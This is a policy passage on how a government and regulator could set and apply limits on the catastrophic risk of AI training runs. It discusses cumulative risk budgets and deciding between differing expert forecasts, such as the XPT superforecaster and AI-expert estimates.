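A limit on the risk from each run isn't enough if there are many runs. Twenty runs in a year, each with a 0.1% risk, would together carry a risk of about 2%. Parliament would need to set a limit on the total risk and let the regulator divide it among applicants, much as aviation engineers divided their target among about 100 possible failures.

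The decision is easier if every forecast is above the limit. Suppose the five forecasts had ranged from 0.2% to 4%. The highest would be twenty times the lowest, but the regulator wouldn't need to find out who was right, because even the lowest would be twice the limit. If the government thought the benefits justified the run anyway, it should ask parliament to raise the limit rather than look for a sixth forecaster with a lower number.

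Published forecasts can fall on either side of a limit. The XPT's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Both are above the 1% risk that about half of SARA's respondents refused, so a government that adopted 1% as its limit for the century could act without deciding which group to believe. With a limit of 5%, it would have to choose between them or apply a burden of proof. If it also counted individual views, the range would include Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% and fall on both sides of almost any limit. The rules for choosing forecasters can therefore matter as much as the limit, and the government should settle them before it sees the forecasts.
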